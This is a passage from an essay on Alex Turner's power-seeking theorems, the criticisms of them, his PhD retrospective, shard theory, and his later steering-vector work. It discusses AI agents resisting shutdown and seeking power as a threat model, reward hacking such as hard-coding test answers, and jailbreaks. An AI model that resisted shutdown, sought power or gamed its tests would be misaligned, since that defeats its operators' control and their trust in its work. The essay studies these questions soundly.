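This undermines using the 2021 theorem to forecast how trained AI systems will behave, because the theorem is about policies that are optimal for a reward function, and Turner no longer expected training to produce such policies. Instrumental convergence itself is unaffected, and Turner uses it in the same essay to argue that an agent that cares about putting rubbish away would avoid pressing the button, because pressing it could change what the agent cares about. A footnote quotes Quintin Pope, later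 his co-author on shard theory, who thought the AI would probably want to control the button so that nobody else could change its values.

In 2024 Turner wrote that he had misdirected "thousands of hours" on proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. He also joked that he was "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them. Apart from the confusion over reward, he objects that counting the possible functions is a poor guide to which one training will find. Researchers have trained networks to add four-digit numbers using only 992 examples. Almost every possible function that fits those examples gets nearly all other sums wrong, yet the trained networks generalise.

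People dispute how many others had made the mistake. Turner said in the 2022 essay that several alignment researchers he had met already understood the point, perhaps in other words. A reader of his 2024 criticism recalled that people in the field had since 2016 been describing this kind of training as giving more weight to rewarded behaviour. Turner could point to well-known texts that do describe reinforcement learning as building a reward maximiser, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though a defender replied that Bostrom had other algorithms in mind. The dispute hardly matters for the thesis, because Turner had made the mistake himself.

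The objection also has limits. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay's argument to methods that train a network directly on rewarded actions, without planning in a model of the world. Critics replied that even these methods could produce a network that learns to pursue reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions early signs of motivations like reward-seeking in AI systems. Turner has since said he finds such motivations more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is before anyone trains them with it. He still thinks most of what people call "reward hacking" is something else, such as a model writing the expected answers into a program to pass its tests.

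Part of the objection doesn't apply to the 2022 paper. Its result requires that changing the reward function changes what the trained agent does, which could be true even if the agent never cares about reward. In the published version, Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

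But someone would have to show that rearranging the rewards redirects a large trained network in the way the theorem requires. Turner showed this for simple rules and idealised learners in a video game. For advanced AI, he predicted only that agents will tend to seek power to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on, and in his later essay he argues against expecting them to optimise it.

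### Options and human disempowerment

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which would apply even if agents did maximise their rewards. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that people use these theorems to support the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity. That claim requires showing that most agents would seek so much power that humanity lost control for good, not just that power is useful for most goals, or even that most agents would seek some of it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

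An agent can preserve its options without disempowering anyone. In Turner's sense, an agent gains power when it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which could include helping people or saving whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. The theorem about shutdown also doesn't show that an AI would want to disempower humanity. If an AI already wanted to, its resistance to being switched off would make it harder to stop.

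Turner links keeping options open to conquest through an informal argument about resources. An agent with a million dollars and two years can reach many more final states than one with a thousand dollars and two months, so he suggests that optimal agents would tend to seek nearly all available resources, leaving people without them. He calls this speculation, and says in the thesis that he and his co-authors do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER disempower others. Thorstad is therefore right that the theorems do not establish that such agents would disempower people. They do support the narrower claim that if an agent pursues a long-term goal that nobody designed to allow for shutdown, its operators should not assume it will let them switch it off.

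Thorstad challenges even the result about shutdown with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and most reward functions favour going there. If Turner accepts this, he has an easy way to make agents harmless. If he replies that a clever agent would see Dreamland as little different from being switched off, he can no longer base his argument on the number of states.

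The corridor example has the same weakness. If the left corridor has three final states that differ only in the colour of a lamp, going left is better in 72 of the 120 ways to assign five different rewards. The result changes because of how the modeller divided up the world. Turner's version of Montezuma's Revenge with four item rewards partly solves this, since lamp colours have no effect if no reward depends on them, but someone still has to decide which features count.

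Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, puts more weight on another problem, which is that an agent acts on its own values, so what it would do with rearranged values tells us little about its behaviour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way, and adding more crimes to the list would not make it more likely. The number of rearranged goals that favour keeping options open matters only if training could easily have given the agent one of them.

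Turner had partly anticipated this. He wrote in the thesis that we should expect power-seeking from an arbitrary reward function "in the absence of prior information", but that we do have such information, because designers try to choose good reward functions. The 2022 paper allows for this by considering only a limited set of plausible parameters. It can't show which of them designers will choose, or what goals training will produce from them.

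Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation, whereas language models already reproduce many human moral judgements. His point about understanding is persuasive, but an agent can know that something is wrong and still do it, as Turner argued with Minsky's example. The theorems do not settle whether training reliably produces moral motivation, which is the alignment problem.

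The mistakes people make when they write reward functions are unlikely to resemble a random rearrangement. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, rewarding an agent for holding money gives it a direct reason to accumulate money, whatever most other goals would favour. This kind of error may be a better starting point for predicting power-seeking than a count of all possible goals.

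### Whether the research was worth doing

In the comments on *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, a DeepMind researcher asked Turner why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Turner answered that the work was more useful than nothing, but he didn't think people would one day look back and say that alignment might not have been solved without it.

The researcher thought it plausible that others might build on the formal theory to design systems with no incentive to seek power, or systems that seek it only within a safe set of options. The work was also useful for convincing machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard. The commenter had often sent colleagues to the 2021 paper, especially those working on reinforcement learning, because a formal NeurIPS paper suited them much better than *Basic AI Drives*, an older and less technical essay.

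Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended Turner's approach to trained agents in a 2023 paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Thorstad says that, like Turner's papers, it concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and does not show that agents would seek power over people.

Turner's later view weakens the case for the paper as a means of persuasion. Reinforcement learning researchers were a natural audience for a theorem about optimal policies, but they were also the people most likely to take it as a forecast of what their own training methods would produce. In October 2024, Turner wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems he proved for his thesis but felt conflicted about the two papers. He sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people in this way.

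## What the retrospective says went wrong, and how Turner's research changed

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner says he should have stopped working on side effects and power-seeking much earlier. He spends most of the essay explaining why he didn't, and he blames his motives and habits of thought more than his mathematics. He describes six mistakes from his four years in alignment. He says he noticed two of them in 2021 and the other four in spring 2022, so most of his remedies were only a few months old when he published the essay in mid-2022.

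### Working for approval

Turner wanted to be more like Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, alignment researchers who knew a lot about subjects such as general relativity, thermodynamics and information theory. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly out of interest and partly because he felt he had to catch up with them. He thinks he could have noticed this in 2018 if he had been more honest with himself. But a list of prerequisites always gave him an obvious next step, and he would have felt lost trying to learn how to weigh evidence well or decide where to look in an unfamiliar problem, because those skills have no syllabus.

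A reader commented that the motive may have been poor, but that learning the mathematics could still have been the right thing to do. Turner replied that the motive mattered because of what came next. He learned mathematics because he wanted to be like Yudkowsky, and people on LessWrong, the forum where he posted much of his work, praised him for it. The praise strengthened the thoughts that had led him to do it, including the wish to be like Yudkowsky, so he became more inclined to do things for that reason. He explains the robot with the rubbish bin in the same way. His only evidence that this happened to him is his own memory, but it would explain how a motive that led to good work at first could later lead him to choose the wrong work.

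The breadth he envied may also have mattered less than he assumed. Another commenter, who felt bad about having contributed to this pressure, had studied a lot of science mainly because it was exciting. This commenter guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful per hour of study, and recalled that when they offered Christiano an analogy from science, he usually knew the underlying point already from one of those fields.

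Turner's second mistake was trying to seem smart and to leave no opening for criticism. He felt insecure about his credentials and thought other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste, so he set out to become respected first. He kept pursuing respect long after that had stopped being a good reason. He worried about upvotes, about winning arguments, and about someone tearing a post apart over a careless mistake. When he had a promising but unfinished idea, he wanted to settle every open question before publishing it. He now calls this cowardice and social anxiety "dressed up as prudence and skepticism".

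He also deferred too much to high-status people. If one of their comments confused him, he assumed he had misread it and moved on. He would have agreed that this modesty was unproductive, but he never actually thought that such a person was obviously wrong.

His example of doing better comes from psychology. He had read that dogs' salivation at the sight of food is "hard-wired" rather than learned. He doubted this because the genome would have to build a food detector into the dog's brain. After about eight minutes of searching, he found a passage from Ivan Pavlov's original lectures that described puppies a Dr Zitovich had fed only milk for a long time. The puppies did not salivate when Zitovich showed them bread or meat.

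A commenter pointed out that dogs might still have an innate link between recognising food and salivating, and learn only which things are food. Zitovich's puppies can't test this, because they didn't yet know that bread was food. Turner replied that the genome can't simply install a "food" neuron, since a neuron is about food only because of how it connects to the rest of the brain. He thought the genome could probably install a circuit that learns to predict when the dog is about to salivate. The puppies do show that the sentence Turner had read was wrong if taken literally, but working out what is innate takes more work.

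### Was it a mistake to catch up and defer?

One commenter thought Turner was being too hard on himself, and that most of this is a normal part of doing a PhD. Alignment researchers have presumably learned something by now, and the prominent ones probably know a lot of it, so a newcomer can reasonably try to catch up with them to find out what matters. Wanting to impress the teacher works quite well at the start. So does wanting to seem credible, because a researcher can build a reputation through careful work and later use some of it to pursue a riskier idea.

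The commenter's most precise argument is about deference. A beginner who finds a passage confusing is far more likely to have misunderstood it than to have found a mistake. As readers gain experience, their confusion is more likely to mean that the writer is wrong, so they should defer less. The commenter worried that newcomers would take Turner's list as advice to do the opposite from the beginning.

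This seems right about the odds, but besides judging that he was probably mistaken, Turner had stopped checking. Even a student who is nearly always wrong learns something by finding the misunderstanding, and will sometimes discover that they were right. Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, described another problem in a comment. People who spot a simple mistake by someone of higher status tend either to assume it can't be a mistake or to invent a more complicated version of it to avoid seeming insulting, and neither response helps them identify the mistake.

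Turner still benefited from learning from people he admired. He credited some of his sudden improvement in spring 2022 to a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, in which a character notices when he has had the same thought two or three times and asks why it keeps coming back.

### Comfortable problems and borrowed hope

In the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Turner on AXRP, suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt uncomfortable because he wasn't sure where each problem would go in it, and he thought it more sensible to read more papers and let his view improve gradually. He now calls that reasoning a rationalisation. He argues that nobody ever feels ready for such an exercise, and that anyone who finds it entirely comfortable either has solved alignment or is deluded.

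He went back to problems with well-defined boundaries because it felt good to prove new theorems. He says this was a mistake whether or not the theorems turned out to be useful, since he hadn't chosen them by asking what alignment most needed. That is a fair criticism of how he chose, but it leaves open how much the theorems were worth. The diagram might not have led him somewhere better in 2019 either, because he still believed that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward and might have included that error in it.

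The fifth mistake was hiding from himself how little hope he had. In spring 2022 he became more optimistic about alignment because he thought he better understood the problem and the origin of human values. He also became more pessimistic about existing approaches, including AUP, which he found odd because his new understanding didn't seem to give him any specific objection to them. He suspected he had never had much confidence in them. He had clung to the thought that they could work because he didn't want to admit how confused he was, and he felt safe giving them up only once he had another reason for hope.

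He later wrote in the comments that he still thought he had been deluding himself, but he now believed he had also had an objection without noticing it. Researchers often divide alignment into an "outer" problem of specifying a good objective and an "inner" problem of getting the AI to adopt it. As his view of how values form changed, sentences that relied on this division, such as "get the AI to care about a robust outer objective", stopped making clear sense to him. If he is right, he had a better reason to lose confidence than the one the essay gave.

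### Living by a story

The last mistake Turner lists is seeing his life as a narrative. In 2018 he thought of himself as the upstart alignment researcher, learning fast and making friends. When a setback interrupted that story, he felt he had fallen off the right path and nothing would go as it should. He compares this to people who say they are "just not a math person". They may know little mathematics and dislike it, but they turn those facts into an identity, which gives them another reason not to try.

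One reader doubted that anyone can do without narratives. People may need them by nature, in which case someone who swears them off will keep acting out bad ones but lose the ability to notice them. The reader half expected Turner to write a post saying so in five years. The reader also argued that other people rely on the account a person gives of themselves, and that someone who ignores their own account will seem untrustworthy.

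Turner said he'd had the same worry several times, but it didn't trouble him much. He also doubted that the genome could specify anything as complex as a narrative. Another commenter replied with the example of *Elite*, a 1984 video game with 2,048 star systems. Its designers couldn't fit that many into memory, so the program generates them from a few fixed starting numbers. Every player finds a system called Enata in the third galaxy, although it isn't written anywhere in the code. The commenter suggested that genes might produce narratives just as reliably and indirectly. Turner strongly agreed that this kind of thing was plausible, and said it was his leading explanation for why people find it natural to reason about three dimensions and not four.

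The commenters then argued over whether a narrative differs from a model of oneself. One described a man who had always thought of himself as spontaneous and disorganised, and who lived with unexplained anxiety. He eventually noticed that he felt best after planning something and doing it, so he began to organise his life, and the anxiety went away. One side thought he had replaced a bad narrative with a more accurate one. The other side replied that a real model changes with the evidence, and he had ignored the evidence for years. Little of this disagreement bears on Turner's advice. He had allowed in the essay that people may want to use narratives, provided they check that the narratives aren't controlling them, and a defender of narratives eventually agreed that it is a mistake to treat them as primary.

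### Habits and achievements

Turner recommends two habits that he wishes he'd had in 2018. One is to separate observations from inferences. "People often say they're afraid to die" is an observation, while the claim that fear of death is hard-wired is an inference. He thinks people often mistake inferences for observations.

The other is to ask for examples. If a friend says he is too shy, general reassurance won't help much, but you can go over a particular conversation that stalled and work out why. Turner applies the same rule to alignment proposals. Someone who promises that an AI will "faithfully reproduce human judgments" should explain what good that would do and how. He also applies it to himself. When he couldn't give a concrete case in an online chat about how one value might bargain with others inside a mind, he concluded that he didn't really know what he was talking about.

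When a reader asked what he does when he gets stuck, Turner gave a long list that included looking for information he had ignored, trying to prove that the problem can't be solved and then attacking the proof's weakest step, and imagining a smug critic explaining why he will never understand it. He also replaces general questions with specific cases. To study why agents seek power, for example, he would draw a few small MDPs on a whiteboard and see what smart agents tend to do in them for most goals.

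Turner was proud of having left computational chemistry, of the mathematics he had learned despite his insecurity, and of having written two NeurIPS spotlight papers when he had once been bad at academic writing. He was also proud of what he calls "rationality escape velocity", meaning that he now notices when he is stuck or thinking badly, does something about it, and gets better at doing so. His main regret was not having expected more of himself.

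It is hard to know how much his methods contributed to this. One reader with a similar history wondered whether people with quite different experiences reach the same conclusions by growing up, but each credit their own experiences. Another reader had independently noticed that Turner's thinking and writing improved during 2022. That supports his claim to have changed, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from his habits rather than from four years' practice or a new collaborator.

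### Why neuroscientists don't wirehead

The new collaborator was Pope, then a little-known researcher, who came to Turner in early 2022 and asked why neuroscientists don't *wirehead*, or stimulate their own reward systems directly, when they know more than anyone about how to do it. Evolution can't have bred an aversion to brain electrodes, because they didn't exist, and the nearest thing our ancestors had was psychoactive drugs. If people have a broader aversion to tampering with their own rewards, it has generalised remarkably well to a situation nothing like the ones in which it arose. People would like future AIs to generalise in the same way.

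After a few days, Turner noticed that he intuitively expected Pope to be broadly right. He hadn't let himself think so because believing that alignment was solvable seemed insufficiently sceptical. He thought there was about a 5% chance that this line of thought was a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment. Previously he would have waited until he understood every part, but given what was at stake, he decided to promote it at once and accept a 95% chance of looking a little silly.

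The calculation explains why he stopped protecting his reputation, but it is a weak test of whether an idea is good. When human survival is at stake, even a 0.5% chance of success would outweigh some embarrassment, so many bad ideas would pass the test. The calculation also leaves out the time of the people he was asking to pay attention.

The result was shard theory, which Turner and Pope developed during 2022. They started from the view that a trained mind, whether a brain or an artificial network, represents its situation using learned concepts, such as whether a friend is present. Training attaches influences on behaviour, called *shards*, to these concepts. A shard becomes active in situations like those that formed it, and the active shards together produce behaviour.

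For example, to predict what a man will do when he next sees his mother, Turner would ask how their last meeting went, whether the man is shy, and whether he will be tired, rather than work out the best way to achieve a fixed life goal. The theory also offers a reason why people care more about those they can see. Someone's concern for a friend probably formed while the friend was in the room, so it is most likely to become active when the friend is there again.

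If AI systems work like this, asking what single goal an AI will have is a poor starting point. Turner inferred that designers needn't give an AI perfect values. The stronger its shards for human welfare, the more that welfare counts in its decisions. This picture is more hopeful than the one in his thesis, but it depends on how conflicts between shards are resolved. An AI could give human welfare some weight and still harm people when other motives prevail.

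In October 2024, Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct. He said that he and Pope had never got far into its most interesting parts, because they underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions. He wished they had called it a "frame" instead of a theory and set out their claims as a series of propositions, which are easier to criticise and make mistakes easier to notice. He also found it harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be than a person's. The urge to be defensible evidently had some benefit as well as harm, since by ignoring it Turner got the idea out quickly, but in a form that critics found hard to test.

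### From argument to experiment

At the end of 2022, Turner switched from theory to experiments because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete impact. He was also tired of arguing on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, a co-author of his first power-seeking paper, persuaded him that arguing online achieves little. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him that if he wanted people to accept his picture of the world, he should use it to do something they couldn't, then explain the theory when they asked how.

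Turner began with a network trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. He and his collaborators expected it to have several goals that depended on the situation, and they report finding them. They could often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing a single number inside the network. They also found a "cheese vector", a pattern of internal activity that they could subtract to make the mouse ignore the cheese.

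This is a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations while it runs, to shift its behaviour without retraining it. After seeing the trick work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% chance that it would be a big deal for language models. He and a team of junior researchers then tried it on GPT-2-XL, an early language model. They could make a vector from just two prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The method did better than earlier ones at making negative text positive and at reducing toxic language, and it inspired dozens of papers.

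His later work stayed experimental. In 2024 he mentored a project on *gradient routing*, which controls which training examples change which parts of a network, so that an unwanted capability ends up in one region and developers can remove it. At Google DeepMind in 2025, he worked on *consistency training*, which teaches a model to answer as it would if irrelevant cues in the prompt were absent. Such cues include jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to defeat the model's safety training, and mentions of what the user believes. Unlike the 2021 theorem, neither method requires an AI to be an optimal agent with a known reward function.

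### Admitting mistakes later on

Steering vectors also tested whether Turner could still admit being wrong. He had thought that a language model learns various modes, including a truthful one that isn't always strongly active, and that a suitable vector should activate it. At Google DeepMind, he and Mark Kurzeja trained such vectors for the first version of Gemini 1.5, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by more than 10%. When they moved to the second version, prompting the model well had become much more effective. The vectors couldn't beat good prompting, and the project ended.

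In January 2025, Turner added this to a list on his website of things he got significantly wrong. He writes that he felt himself starting to make excuses as the results came in. He asked himself what hurt most and realized it was losing a bet. He made himself say aloud that he had been wrong to be excited about the research and that another alignment researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been more right. After that, he says, the rest was easier. He counts the result as slight evidence against shard theory and his understanding of how models work, though he wasn't sure exactly how to change his beliefs.

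This is better than a general admission that he can be wrong, because Turner names the prediction, the result, the person who disagreed with him and the theory that lost some support. But it was a fairly easy case, since a benchmark score and a bet could settle the matter. He had no such test for his error about reward, which he overlooked for years despite examining his motives at length. He dates that entry 25 July 2022, and it is missing from the retrospective, which lists the power-seeking papers among his achievements.

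The page also has an entry on the 2024 US presidential election. Turner at one point gave Kamala Harris an 80% chance of winning, largely because turnout looked high and he believed high turnout had historically favoured Democrats. While writing the entry, he looked for a link to support that belief and found it was false.
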